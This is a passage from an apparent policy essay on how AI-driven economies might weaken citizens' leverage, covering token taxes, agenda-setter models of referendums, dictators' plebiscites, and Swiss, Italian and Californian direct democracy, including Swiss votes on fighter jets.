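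Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, so their income doesn't depend on whether their own citizens can afford to buy anything. But an AI company that sold its services to domestic households would need those households to have money. People who had lost their jobs might therefore still have some leverage as customers, though only as long as they had an income from somewhere. Irwin and colleagues borrow a distinction between an economy in which machines do much of the work but people remain the main consumers, and a more extreme one in which AI systems consume resources as well. In the second, people would lose their leverage as customers too.

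### Taxing and sharing AI income

Most governments rely heavily on taxing work, and a simple formula shows how quickly that source could shrink. Let *w* be labour's share of national income and *ε* a measure of how much the taxable income from work shrinks when the tax on it rises. According to a model by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, which Irwin and colleagues use, the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of the economy, is

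*w* / (1 + *εw*).

If *ε* is 1, a value chosen for illustration, a government can raise at most 37.5% of national income when labour's share is 60%, roughly the long-run American level. The maximum falls to 23% when labour's share is 30%, and to 9% when it is 10%.

To replace the lost revenue, governments could raise taxes on company profits, charge firms that dismiss workers in order to automate, or stop firms from deducting the cost of automation from their tax bills. Irwin and colleagues prefer a *token tax*, a surcharge on AI use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and companies already bill customers by the token. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

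The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, wherever the model runs. This avoids much of the problem of companies moving profits between countries and gives poorer countries a share. Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would check how many tokens the AI companies had sold. If outside tests could not establish the number, they would apply a standard rate, and as a last resort they would inspect the system from inside. But a firm that is both the cloud company and the AI company would be checking its own tax bill. It is also unclear how to tax people who run models on their own machines.

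A larger weakness is that the token tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax on that use, even though lost taxes on such jobs are a main reason for having one. Governments could extend the tax to business use, but that would slow useful automation too. Voters may also be unwilling to tax the wealthy, as the Swiss were in 2025 when they rejected a tax on large inheritances.

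A public wealth fund that held shares in AI companies and paid citizens the dividends would handle profits that can be moved between countries better than most taxes do, because a shareholder owns part of a company's profits wherever the company records them. The controlling owners could still put their most valuable new systems into a separate company. Alaska's experience suggests that citizens should also ask who can cut the payments and whether a court would prevent the cuts.

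### Payments and obedience

Irwin and colleagues cite rentier states as a warning and want governments to pass the tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. But the tax would itself make the state depend on AI income. Passing it early would help only if the law also made the payments hard to withdraw.

They overstate one part of the comparison, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. These two countries are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

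According to Kiren Chaudhry, whose research Ross cites, governments in the Middle East used oil money in the 1970s to destroy independent civic institutions and set up others that served the state's political aims. An AI dividend could have a similar effect if officials decided who received it. Someone who depended on the state for rent and food would hesitate to join a protest. A union whose members had no employer could collect dues only from money the government had paid them.

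Paying everyone the same amount makes it harder for a government to punish its critics. Alaska pays every eligible resident an equal dividend, so the governor who halved it had to halve it for everyone, including his own supporters, and could not single out his critics. A payment that depended on good behaviour, or that an AI system adjusted for each person, would let a government target them. Equal payments also give millions of people the same reason to oppose a cut, much as pensioners' shared interest makes pensions hard to cut in many democracies.

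Pensioners have political influence because they vote and governments accept the results, not because anyone needs their work. They are a counterexample to the idea that people without economic value must lose political power. But they live among workers, taxpayers and soldiers, many of whom are their children and expect to become pensioners. If everyone lived on a state payment, pensioners would no longer have allies whose work the government needed.

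## Whether it matters who puts the question to voters

In Alaska's 1999 vote on its oil fund, the governor and legislature wrote the question, chose the date and still lost by almost five to one. Most rulers who call a referendum do much better, and some have used referendums to dissolve a parliament or stay in power after a coup. The *agenda setter* is whoever decides what to ask voters and when. If agenda setters nearly always get what they want, a rule that presidents must win a popular vote may restrain them very little.

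### Take it or leave it

Many American school districts have needed voters' approval for their budgets. The people who propose these budgets, such as school superintendents, often want to spend more than most voters do. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much spending a proposer can get approved when voters must choose between the proposal and whatever the law provides if they reject it.

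Suppose again that the median voter wants 5 on a line from 0 to 10, and likes a policy less the further it is from 5. The setter wants 10. If voters refuse the proposal, the policy will be 1, which is 4 away from 5. A proposal of 9 is also 4 away, so the median voter is indifferent between the two. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, so the setter proposes 9. The median voter would much prefer 5, but 5 is not on the ballot.

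If the fallback were 4, refusing would leave the median voter only 1 away from their ideal, so the setter could get at most 6.

| Policy if voters refuse | Highest policy the setter can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7, by leaving things as they are |

The setter gains most when rejecting the proposal would leave voters worst off. Oddly, this means voters can be better off if the law lets the setter do something without asking them. For example, a superintendent who can spend nothing without a vote gets 10, while one who can already spend 4 without a vote gets only 6.

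Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its budget often had to fall back on very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, such a district could still spend at least as much as it had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this change sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with little or no school funding.

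Romer and Rosenthal compare the setter to a monopolist, whose power depends on keeping competitors out. A citizens' initiative that put 5 on the ballot would end the monopoly.

A setter who can keep making proposals may have even more power. Suppose three equal groups of voters, A, B and C, each receive 4 from a state budget of 12, leaving nothing for the ruler. The ruler first proposes 5 for A and 5 for B, keeping 2. A and B vote yes. The next proposal gives 6 to A and 1 to C, and the ruler keeps 5. The last gives 1 to B and 2 to C, and the ruler keeps 9. Each proposal wins the votes of two groups out of three, yet all three groups end up with less than they started with.

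These voters are short-sighted, but foresight might not protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that a setter who can make one proposal after another gets their favorite outcome, whatever the original fallback, even if voters anticipate the later proposals. The result holds for many kinds of decision, including how to divide money. It concerns legislatures, which can vote several times in a day. National referendums are slower and more expensive, so a ruler would find it harder to use them for repeated proposals.

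### What an emergency does to the fallback

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the fallback, and the setter cannot change it. A president who asks for emergency powers has more freedom, because the fallback is whatever voters think will happen if they refuse. If an attack makes voters expect a fallback of 1 instead of 4, the president can get 9 instead of 6, even though what voters want has not changed.

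A president therefore gains from controlling when the vote is held. Suppose the fallback looks to voters like 4 in three years out of four and like 1 in the other year. A vote on a date fixed long in advance would give the president 6.75 on average. A president who could choose the date would wait for a year when the fallback looked like 1, get 9, and keep those powers in better years unless they expired.

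A ruler who asks voters for more power can also make a no vote look more dangerous, much as a court found that Yoon had used drone flights to try to create a pretext for martial law. A president who commanded an automated police force could more simply withdraw patrols from a few cities before the vote and blame the resulting crime on a lack of authority, without the risk that human officers would leak the plan.

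The model also complicates the case for giving emergency powers an expiry date. In the 1970s the US Congress considered a bill under which federal programmes would have to be reauthorised at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies under review, because legislators might accept an inflated budget to avoid losing a programme they valued. Similarly, if a country's automated air defences had to shut down when the emergency powers expired, a president could demand almost anything for keeping them running. An expiry date restrains the president better if the forces then return to their ordinary rules instead of shutting down.

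The model makes setters look stronger than they are because it assumes they know exactly what voters will accept, and so never lose a vote. Real rulers have to guess, and opinion polls can be wrong.

### Plebiscites under dictators

A dictator who calls a referendum chooses the question and the date, and usually controls the campaign and the count. Penadés and Velasco (2023) found in *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* that more than 41% of the autocratic regimes they studied between 1946 and 2008 held at least one referendum. They treat these votes as plebiscites because the executive was nearly always behind them, even when the law supposedly required a vote. Dictators almost never lost, and Pinochet's defeat in 1988 is famous partly because it was so unusual.

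The main analysis covers 268 regimes and controls for income, economic reliance on natural resources, other kinds of election and the type of regime. Regimes that held at least one plebiscite lasted over 46% longer, so one that would otherwise have survived for 10 years would have lasted between 14 and 15. Under a different statistical method, their risk of ending in any given year was about 27% lower. This gap in risk was not visible in a regime's first few years and was widest between the tenth and twentieth.

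Penadés and Velasco looked for the reasons and found that the risk of a coup fell in the first few years after a plebiscite, stayed low for about ten years and then returned to normal. Large protests followed a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker because the effect was clear only when the analysis accounted for the time since other elections, including presidential ones. The published coefficients from that analysis imply that the risk of large protests is lowest about five years after the plebiscite and returns to its starting level after about eleven.

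Even a vote that people suspect is rigged could have these effects. Opponents of a regime need to know that many others share their opinion before they take to the streets, and an overwhelming Yes hides this from them. Someone who voted Yes out of fear cannot tell how many neighbours did the same. During Pinochet's 1978 plebiscite, underground leaflets urged Chileans not to say yes when they meant no. People inside the regime, meanwhile, learn that the ruler can still get officials across the country to organise a huge vote and deliver the result the ruler wants. Singh's work on coups suggests that officers watch for such signals, so a vote can help keep an army united behind a ruler as well as turn it against one.

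Dictators also choose questions that divide their rivals. Franco asked Spaniards to make their country a monarchy whose future king he would name, which made his rule easier for royalist officers to accept. The method can fail, as it did in 1953, when Iran's government used a referendum to dissolve parliament and soon afterwards fell to a coup backed by the United States.

There are good reasons to doubt that plebiscites cause all of the extra survival. Penadés and Velasco's survival analysis records only whether a regime ever held one. A regime that falls in its second year has had little time to hold one, so the group with plebiscites would contain more long-lived regimes even if the votes had no effect. Dictators tend to hold plebiscites early, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

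Secure rulers may also be more willing to call a vote, although Penadés and Velasco's earlier work found that plebiscites were more likely under the kinds of dictator whose personal position is less stable, such as military rulers. For coups and protests, they could not get a usable result when they compared each regime only with its own past, the check that made the effect of oil disappear in Ross's first study. Penadés and Velasco's fullest models also use only about 500 yearly observations, compared with more than 1,200 in their simplest ones. The study is fairly strong evidence that plebiscites seldom endanger dictators, but weaker evidence that they keep dictators in power.

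In *The Rise of Referendums*, Qvortrup (2017) takes a much more favourable view of popular votes. He finds that the number of plebiscites in dictatorships had fallen, that constitutional rules led to many of the referendums in democracies, and that populist leaders who pushed for a vote generally did not get the result they wanted. These findings are compatible with Penadés and Velasco's, because a leader who controls only the question is in a much weaker position than one who also controls the newspapers and the vote count.

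### Votes that rulers won

Military rulers in Africa have continued to use plebiscites. *The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the juntas of Mali and Chad entrenched themselves through constitutional referendums in 2023, and Gabon's did so in 2024. Guinea's junta held its own in September 2025. The draft constitution strengthened the presidency and allowed military leaders to stay in power. The media faced severe restrictions, and opposition groups boycotted the vote. Officials reported 89% in favour on a turnout of 88%, though opponents said they had seen no such crowds at polling stations. Mamady Doumbouya, who led the 2021 coup and had promised not to run for president, ran later in 2025 and won.

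Qatar's rulers used a referendum to end elections to the country's advisory council. In 2021, Qataris elected most of the council's members for the first time. In November 2024, three weeks after the emir proposed the referendum, about 90% of voters approved constitutional changes under which he would appoint all its members.

Hungary's "Voks 2025" was closer to a government survey than a referendum. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán used it to ask whether Ukraine should join the European Union, and people answered online or on paper. Labud and colleagues explain that it had no legal basis and that nobody could independently verify the result. The government announced that 95% of participants had said no, and Orbán cited the figure in his dealings with the EU. The survey gave him a popular mandate to point to when he refused something, but it put no limit on what he could do.

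Turkey's 2017 referendum was much more competitive. It abolished the office of prime minister and gave the president executive power and the right to make some senior judicial appointments. Yes won by 51.41% to 48.59%, a margin of about 1.38 million votes. The fullest account by outside observers is OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Turkey Constitutional Referendum 16 April 2017* (2017), from the election-monitoring office of a security organisation whose members include Turkey.

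The vote took place under a state of emergency that the government had declared after a failed coup the previous July. By then it had dismissed over 150,000 civil servants and was still detaining over 40,000 people. Officials banned some No events, and several senior figures compared No supporters to terrorist sympathisers. Civil society groups could not hold campaign events. Voters had to give a single answer to 18 amendments affecting 72 articles of the constitution, on matters as different as the size of parliament and the powers of the president.

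On voting day, after counting had begun in some places, the electoral board ruled that ballots without an official stamp were valid, although the law made them invalid. The board could not say how many ballots this affected. The main opposition party alleged that there might be more than a million, not far below the margin of victory. Nobody can tell whether the ruling changed the result, because the board rejected every appeal and no court could review its decisions. OSCE/ODIHR nonetheless judged that officials had generally administered the technical side well and that the day had been orderly. Nearly half of those voting still said no, which suggests that the president might have lost if the campaign had been fair.

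### Ecuador's four refusals

President Daniel Noboa of Ecuador had won every vote he had taken part in since 2023, including earlier referendums. In November 2025 he put four questions to voters and lost all of them (International IDEA, *Ecuadorians vote ‘no’ in referendum and popular consultation*, 2025).

| Noboa's proposal | Voted against |
|---|---|
| Elect an assembly to write a new constitution | 61.8% |
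| Lift the ban on foreign military bases | 60.8% |
| End public funding of political parties | 58.3% |
| Cut the number of legislators from 151 to 73 | 53.7% |

Noboa had most of the advantages of an agenda setter. He wrote the questions, and *The People's Verdict* (Martínez-Moscoso, 2025) argues that he called the vote when he did because he was in conflict with the Constitutional Court, which had struck down several of his emergency decrees and security laws. A state of exception was in force in several regions. He included two of the questions, on party funding and the number of legislators, mainly to attract voters who might then approve the rest. A week before the vote, polls predicted that he would win all four.

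But voters could answer each question separately, and they rejected even the proposals included to attract their support. Few parties registered to oppose the government, and those that did campaigned weakly. Unions, professional associations, academics and other civil society groups did most of the campaigning, arguing that a new constitution could weaken existing rights. Noboa had said that it would be shorter, with at most 180 articles, but planned to reveal the details only after the vote. An official's suggestion that a foreign base might go on the Galápagos Islands also hurt the government's campaign.

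The Constitutional Court had also limited what Noboa could win by ruling that a constituent assembly could not have unlimited powers and that judges could review the text it produced. Noboa first put forward the question about an assembly without the prior court review that the law required. The electoral council then consulted the court, which approved the question.

In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the outcome of refusing was not very bad for voters. They would keep a constitution that many of them valued, and Martínez-Moscoso notes that they could still amend it by ordinary procedures. Crime was severe, but it had not improved after earlier measures Noboa had called necessary, so voters had some reason to doubt that refusing him would make it worse.

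The count in November was credible enough for the government to accept. Noboa conceded that night, writing, "We respect the will of the Ecuadoran people," according to DW (2025). The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reported that its observers had found the vote and count in Ecuador's presidential run-off seven months earlier transparent and reliable, though they wanted a better-balanced campaign.

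His concession is only modest evidence of how rulers who stand to lose power would respond to defeat. He still had almost four years left in his term, a majority in the legislature and more than 50% support, so he had little to gain from defying the result. He soon appointed a former constitutional judge as his chief legal adviser. Martínez-Moscoso thinks he may have intended to stay within the law, or wanted expert help in weakening the court through legislation. As a president with a legislative majority, he still had other ways to change the constitution after voters blocked one.

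### Conditions for a vote that constrains

All of the leaders controlled the question and the timing, so that control does not explain why only Ecuador's president lost. The votes differed more in how the campaign and the count were run. Ecuadorians could campaign freely enough for a loose coalition to defeat a popular president, and the authorities reported his defeat. Guinea's junta restricted the campaign and announced its own victory. Turkey was in between, with an unfair campaign, a disputed count and a narrow win. Five votes are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, and Ecuador also had a more independent court than the others.

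A free campaign and an honest count therefore come first, because the wording of the question hardly matters without them. Emergency restrictions on meetings and the media must not apply to the campaign, officials must not change the counting rules on voting day, and a court must be able to review the result. OSCE/ODIHR recommended similar measures to Turkey. It also suggested publishing provisional results for each polling station during the count, which would let opponents check the total, as opponents in Chile did in 1988.

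The remaining conditions limit the setter's advantages. The law should fix the date, or at least the event that makes a vote necessary, and specify a tolerable fallback if voters reject the proposal. Voters should have the full text in advance and be able to vote separately on unrelated proposals. If a proposal fails, the executive should have to wait before trying it again. The most effective protection may be to let the opposition or a group of citizens put a rival proposal on the same ballot, since this ends the setter's monopoly over what voters can choose.

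The size of the required majority matters too. In October 2025 Nauru's government proposed extending the legislature's term from three to four years. The proposal needed two-thirds of the vote and got less than half. In the model, a two-thirds rule means the setter has to satisfy a voter less sympathetic than the median. If that voter wants 4 and the fallback is 1, the most the setter can get drops from 9 to 7.

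Turnout requirements can also help a government defeat a vote it opposes. Italian law invalidates some referendums unless half the electorate takes part. In June 2025 the Italian government opposed five proposals to change laws on employment and citizenship, and asked people to stay at home. Most of those who voted supported all five, but they failed because turnout was too low. A ruler could defeat a popular vote to end a state of emergency in the same way, so a turnout requirement is safer when it applies only to votes that would give a ruler more power.

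### A question about automated forces

In a hypothetical country, the law lets the president use automated police and soldiers at home only with the approval of a court and several senior officials. Saboteurs attack the country's power stations. The president announces a vote in three weeks on the question "Should the president take direct command of our automated forces to protect the nation until the emergency is over?" If voters say no, the forces will have to withdraw from the power stations.

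On a scale from 0 (the president has no authority over these forces at home) to 10 (complete authority), the median voter wants 5, perhaps a month of wider powers with a judge able to stop any operation. Most people think that leaving the power stations unguarded would be about as bad as a 1. The president can therefore ask for 9, which is no further from 5 than 1 is. The wording suits this strategy well because it combines protection, which nearly everyone wants, with personal command, which many people do not want, and lets the president decide when the emergency is over.

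| Rules for the vote | Authority the president can win |
|---|---|
| As announced | 9 |
| A two-thirds majority, with the forces still withdrawing after a No | 7 |
| A simple majority, with the forces staying under the ordinary rules after a No (4) | 6 |
| A simple majority, with a rival proposal of 5 on the ballot | 5 |
| A two-thirds majority, with the ordinary rules as the fallback | 4, so no increase |

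Changing what happens after a No vote reduces the president's gain more than requiring a two-thirds majority does. Doing both prevents any increase in the president's authority, including the move to 5 that the median voter wants. Blocking that increase might be a serious mistake if the attacks are real. In this example, a rival proposal produces exactly the amount of authority the median voter wants, but opponents must be able to draft it and campaign for it in three weeks.

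Speed is the hardest practical problem. Nobody can organise a fair referendum while saboteurs are attacking power stations, and a campaign of several months would be useless as a first response. The president would have to act at once under the ordinary rules. The legislature could grant wider powers for a fixed period, and keeping them longer would require a referendum. The powers would lapse automatically if the government postponed the referendum or lost it, so delay would hurt the president.

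The ballot question should also state which powers it grants, where they apply and when they end, and it should treat policing separately from defence against foreign attack. A voter could then support armed machines around power stations but oppose using them at demonstrations. Officials would have to keep the machines away from polling stations. In Turkey there were widespread reports of police in and around polling stations, some checking voters' papers, and an armed robot at the door could intimidate voters at least as much.

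None of these rules would matter if the automated forces would obey the president's direct command regardless of the vote. Noboa could not create a constituent assembly just by ordering one, but a president with such forces could lose the vote and give the order anyway. The machines would therefore have to reject such an order until an independent body certified a Yes vote.

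## Whether direct democracy works for large countries and for the world

Most of what researchers know about votes that citizens can force comes from Switzerland, a country of nine million people. Switzerland held about 700 of the more than 3,000 national referendums since 1791 in the database that Labud and colleagues use. Italy was the largest of the ten countries and territories that held national votes in 2025. The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI companies, have never held a national referendum. Anyone who wants voters there to control automated forces needs some reason to think the Swiss experience would carry over.

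### What grows with the electorate

Counting votes is practical for an electorate of almost any size. Each polling station counts its own votes, so a country with fifty times as many voters needs fifty times as many polling stations but hardly any more time. In 2005 Brazil held a referendum on banning the sale of guns and ammunition to civilians. About 95 million people voted, and 64% opposed the ban.

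Discussion is different because a meeting where everyone has the right to speak grows longer in proportion to the number of people. In *On Democracy* (1998), the political theorist Robert Dahl used simple arithmetic to show that giving each person even one minute soon becomes impossible as the group grows.

| Group | People | Time for everyone to speak for one minute |
|---|---|---|
| A citizens' assembly | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
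| The assembly of ancient Athens, at its quorum for certain decisions | 6,000 | 100 hours |
| Swiss voters | 5.5 million | 10 years, day and night |
| American voters | 240 million | 457 years |
| The world's adults | 5.8 billion | 11,000 years |

Dahl concluded that citizens of a larger democracy can take less direct part in its decisions and have to delegate more of them. Electing representatives doesn't avoid the problem, because they don't have time to talk to everyone they represent. A member of the US House of Representatives has about 760,000 constituents, and talking to each of them for ten minutes would take 63 years of full-time work.

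People can talk in millions of small groups at once, but those conversations don't produce a single proposal, so someone has to choose which ideas reach the ballot. If voters in any country could study ten national questions a year, there would be one question for every 550,000 voters in Switzerland and one for every 24 million in the United States. An American would vote on as many questions as a Swiss voter but have less than a fortieth of the chance to propose one.

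Campaigning is also harder for ordinary citizens in a larger country. Reaching every voter costs more, and although a cause has more supporters to share the cost, each has less reason to give because one donation makes less difference. A company whose profits depend on the result doesn't have this difficulty. Public rules can help, such as Brazil's decision to give both sides of its gun referendum equal free broadcasting time. Support for the ban, which early polls had put well above half, fell to 36%.

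Large countries can also hold votes in smaller units, as the United States does in its states and Switzerland does in its cantons. The Swiss cantons held close to 100 referendums in 2025, including 15 in Geneva. This works for decisions about schools, rents and data centres, but a state or canton cannot decide what a national army buys.

### From signature to vote in Switzerland

According to ch.ch's official guide, *Popular initiative*, a committee of 7 to 27 Swiss voters starts an initiative by drafting an amendment to the constitution and registering it with the Federal Chancellery, which translates it. The committee then has 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures, about 1.8% of the electorate. Local authorities check each signature against the electoral register. Parliament can declare an initiative invalid if it combines unrelated subjects or would violate binding international law,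 such as the bans on torture and slavery.

Parliament then debates the proposal and may answer it with one of its own. A *direct counter-proposal* is a rival amendment on the same ballot. Voters say whether they prefer each version to the existing constitution, and which they would choose if both won. This gives them an option missing from the take-it-or-leave-it votes in Romer and Rosenthal's model. An *indirect counter-proposal* is an ordinary law, which can take effect if the committee withdraws its initiative or voters reject it.

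An amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Six of the 26 cantons have half a vote each, so it must win 12 of the 23 canton votes. In November 2020 the Swiss voted on an initiative to make companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage by their subsidiaries abroad. It won 50.7% of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. Parliament's counter-proposal, a law that mainly required companies to report on such risks, came into force instead. The campaign therefore changed the law, but much less than a majority of voters wanted.

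Years may pass between the delivery of the signatures and the vote, according to ch.ch. An optional referendum on a law needs only a majority of voters, and it is quicker because the text already exists. After parliament relaxed arms export rules in December 2025, opponents delivered their signatures the following April, and the vote took place in November, 11 months after the law passed.

Turnout in Swiss votes has averaged a little over 40% in recent decades, according to About Switzerland, so a fairly small share of citizens can decide a close vote. Swissinfo notes that voters have also tended to follow the advice of the government and parliament. Switzerland has remained governable despite frequent votes, partly because the authorities usually win.

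### Voting on the army

The Swiss vote on military matters far more often than anyone else. Swissinfo counted 24 such votes between 1977 and the summer of 2020, and the authorities lost only four. They lost in 1987, for example, when voters backed an initiative to stop the army from building a training ground on protected wetlands.

Two years later a pacifist group used an initiative to propose abolishing the army. Its leaders thought 20–25% of the vote would be a good result (Felber 2022, *Die Armeeabschaffungsinitiative der Gruppe für eine Schweiz ohne Armee (GSoA) von 1989*). On 26 November 1989, shortly after the fall of the Berlin Wall, 35.6% voted for abolition on a turnout of 69.2%. The official count was 1,904,476 against and 1,052,442 in favour (Bundesrat 1990).

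A survey after the vote found that about a third of those who voted yes mainly wanted to send the army a message. The message may have had an effect, since voters approved civilian service as an alternative to military service in 1992, after rejecting it in 1977 and 1984. Military spending also fell, though it was falling throughout the West as the Cold War ended. Felber thinks the initiative probably helped speed up changes that also had other causes. When the group tried again in 2001, only 22% of voters agreed, according to Swissinfo.

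Fighter jets were more controversial. In 1993, 42.8% of voters chose to stop the purchase of American F/A-18s. The National Interest's *Why Switzerland Has Voted ‘Yes’ On Getting New Fighter Jets (Maybe F-35s?)* suggests this vote may have led to an unwritten understanding that the government would consult voters about later jets.

Swiss law does not require such a consultation. GPK-N's *Fixpreis F-35A* (2026), a report by a parliamentary oversight committee, explains that arms purchases are not normally open to a referendum because parliament approves the money as a spending commitment, not as a law. Citizens could challenge the purchase of 22 Swedish Gripen jets in 2014 only because the government had set up a special fund by law to pay for them. In that referendum, 53.4% voted against the purchase (Swissinfo, 2014).

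For the next attempt to buy fighter jets, parliament deliberately chose a type of decision that citizens could challenge. In September 2020, voters approved spending up to 6 billion francs on new jets. Turnout was nearly 60%, according to Jennings (2020), and the margin was 8,670 votes, according to Scramble's *Swiss referendum votes YES to buy new fighter jets* (2020). The ballot did not specify the model or number of jets, and the government chose 36 American F-35As the following year.

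Opponents then collected more than 100,000 signatures for an initiative to stop the F-35, and delivered them in August 2022. The government signed the contract on 19 September, soon after parliament had approved the money, and the campaigners later withdrew their initiative because the purchase had already been made. The government argued that the American offer would have expired before voters could decide. Whatever its motives, the case shows a serious weakness in the initiative as a check on military technology, because an initiative takes years to reach the ballot and the government can quickly sign a contract before then.

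### A price that voters could not enforce

The Swiss government had assured parliament and the public that the price of the F-35s was fixed, but the oversight committee concluded in September 2026 that Switzerland had never secured a flat fixed price. The contract contained a clause about fixed prices, but American law bars the US government from making a profit or a loss on such sales, so Switzerland would have to pay any increase in the manufacturer's price. Swiss auditors had raised doubts in May 2022, four months before the government signed.

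The committee found that very few officials had followed the negotiations closely, and that most of those involved had accepted the claim of a fixed price without studying the contract. Swissinfo's *Swiss government criticised for F-35 price failings* reports that at some stages nobody was checking a colleague's work. In 2025 the US Defense Department formally rejected the Swiss interpretation that the price was fixed. The expected extra cost was between 650 million and 1.3 billion francs, and Switzerland could not contest it in any court.

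The 2020 vote still affected the purchase. The committee says the voters' limit of 6 billion francs was politically clear but not legally binding. In internal comments, the justice ministry (EJPD, 2025) argued that buying fewer aircraft was the only right option after voters had so narrowly approved a capped sum. In March 2026 the government decided to buy about 30 jets instead of 36. Buying all 36 would have cost about 1.1 billion francs more than voters had approved, Swissinfo's Russian service (2026) reported.

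The government still asked for an additional 394 million francs to cover higher prices. It said this respected the limit, which voters had approved in 2018 prices. Parliament agreed on 15 September, a week after the committee's report (Swissinfo's *Parliament approves CHF3.4 billion for Swiss Armed Forces* (2026)). Later that month, a poll found that 65% of respondents opposed continuing with the purchase and 28% supported it (Watson's *Grosse Mehrheit der Schweizer Bevölkerung lehnt Kauf des F-35-Kampfjets ab* (2026)). The wording of the question may have increased the opposition, because it mentioned the failings in the negotiations.

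A non-binding limit from a vote won by a margin of 8,670 thus left the air force with about six fewer aircraft, which is impressive. But voters had decided only how much to spend. For automated weapons, the more important decisions might be which system to buy, who can alter its software and whose orders it follows. A ballot like the one in 2020 would leave all of those to the government.

Voters who can restrain the military don't always want to. In November 2025 more than 80% of Swiss voters rejected an initiative that would have extended compulsory service beyond the existing military service for men. But a year later 54.3% approved the looser arms export rules, which allow sales, with some conditions, to 36 partner countries even when they are involved in a conflict (The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules*). Left-wing parties and campaign groups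 had forced the referendum by gathering 58,767 valid signatures (Fakti's *Switzerland approves freer arms exports*). They lost, but the government had to defend the change in public for most of a year.

### Digital identity and large inheritances

In March 2021, about 64% of Swiss voters rejected a law under which private companies would have issued electronic IDs. Opponents objected to giving companies a basic function of the state. The government then proposed a system that it would mostly run itself. In September 2025, 50.4% of voters accepted this version, a margin of about 21,000 votes.

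This is one of the few cases in which a whole electorate has decided who should control a digital system. It helped that rejecting the law did voters little harm. They could carry on using paper documents, so the government could not frighten them into accepting its first proposal. The second result is harder to interpret. Voters may have narrowly preferred the state to private companies, or nearly half may have distrusted any electronic identity, whoever ran it.

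The Swiss inheritance tax vote of November 2025 is discouraging for anyone who hopes citizens will use initiatives to share out wealth. The Young Socialists proposed a 50% tax on the part of any inheritance or gift above 50 million francs, with the money going to climate policy. 78% of voters rejected the proposal, even though only a few thousand people were rich enough to pay the tax.

Opponents had warned that wealthy families would leave the country, and a voter could reasonably conclude that the tax would raise little money if they did. The warning was also leverage, because owners of mobile wealth could threaten to take it elsewhere. AI companies' profits can move more easily than most family firms, so campaigners for a public share of those profits should expect the same argument. They would have to overcome it among a majority of voters and in a majority of cantons.

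All three initiatives on the Swiss ballot in 2025 lost heavily. One of them, on keeping the economy within environmental limits, won about 30% of the vote. Most earlier Swiss initiatives failed too, and much of their influence came from the counter-proposals and other concessions that parliament made while they were pending.

### Italy and California

Italy and California both have far more people than Switzerland, and both let citizens force a vote, but they leave out parts of the Swiss procedure.

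| | Switzerland | Italy | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electorate | 5.5 million | 51 million | 22 million registered in 2020 |
| What citizens can put to a vote | Constitutional amendments, and laws parliament has just passed | Repeal of all or part of a law | New laws, constitutional amendments and laws just passed |
| Signatures | 100,000 for an initiative | 500,000 | 623,212 for a new law in 2020 |
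| Time to collect them | 18 months | 3 months | 180 days |
| The legislature's response | A counter-proposal | Changing the law before the vote | A deal with the sponsors, or a rival measure |
| Minimum turnout | None | Half the electorate | None |
| Paid television advertising | Banned | Tightly restricted | Unlimited |

Italy's turnout rule is the simplest difference to analyse. It can let a small minority save a law by not voting. Suppose 45% of the electorate wants to repeal a law and will vote, 10% opposes repeal, and the rest will stay at home. If the opponents vote, turnout is 55% and they lose by more than four to one. If they stay at home, turnout is 45%, which is below the required majority, so the vote is void and the law survives.

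In June 2025, the Italian government urged people not to vote on five referendum questions, and turnout was about 30%. Four of the questions dealt with employment law, such as limits on compensation for unfair dismissal, and the fifth would have cut the wait to apply for citizenship from ten years to five. With turnout so low, the proposals might have failed even without the government's appeal. Nobody can tell how many people stayed away deliberately and how many were not interested.

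Referendums sometimes meet the turnout requirement. In June 2011 almost 55% of Italian voters turned out for four votes, the only ones on repealing laws to reach the required turnout between 1997 and 2025. They stopped a return to nuclear power and repealed a law that let the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, postpone his criminal trials by citing official duties. An electorate of around 50 million can therefore remove a legal privilege from its head of government if the subject interests enough people.

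A different rule would guard against tiny turnouts without rewarding abstention. Taiwan requires Yes votes to outnumber No votes and to equal at least a quarter of the electorate. In August 2025 about 4.3 million people voted to restart a nuclear power plant and 1.5 million voted against, but the proposal failed because it needed about 5 million Yes votes. Opponents never gain by staying home under this rule, because No votes don't count toward the required quarter.

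California has no minimum turnout, and its main problem is campaign spending. In 2019 the state legislature passed a law that would have made many drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft employees. The companies responded with Proposition 22, an initiative that kept the drivers as independent contractors with a few benefits. They and their allies spent about $200 million, while opponents spent about $20 million, and the initiative passed in November 2020 by 58.6% to 41.4%.

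About 17 million people voted on the question, so changing the minds of about 1.5 million would have reversed the result. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter by ordinary campaigning costs roughly $100. At that rate, the companies could have persuaded 2 million people and their opponents 200,000. That difference is large enough to have decided the outcome, but this doesn't prove that it did, since each extra dollar probably persuades fewer people than the last, and some voters liked cheap rides regardless of the advertising.

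The companies could also send messages to drivers and passengers through their own apps, and they had threatened to suspend service in the state if they had to hire their drivers. An AI company fighting an initiative could use a popular chatbot in the same way. Proposition 22 also barred the legislature from amending it without a seven-eighths majority, which made it very hard to change. The initiative process was meant to curb business interests, but the companies used it to overrule an elected legislature.

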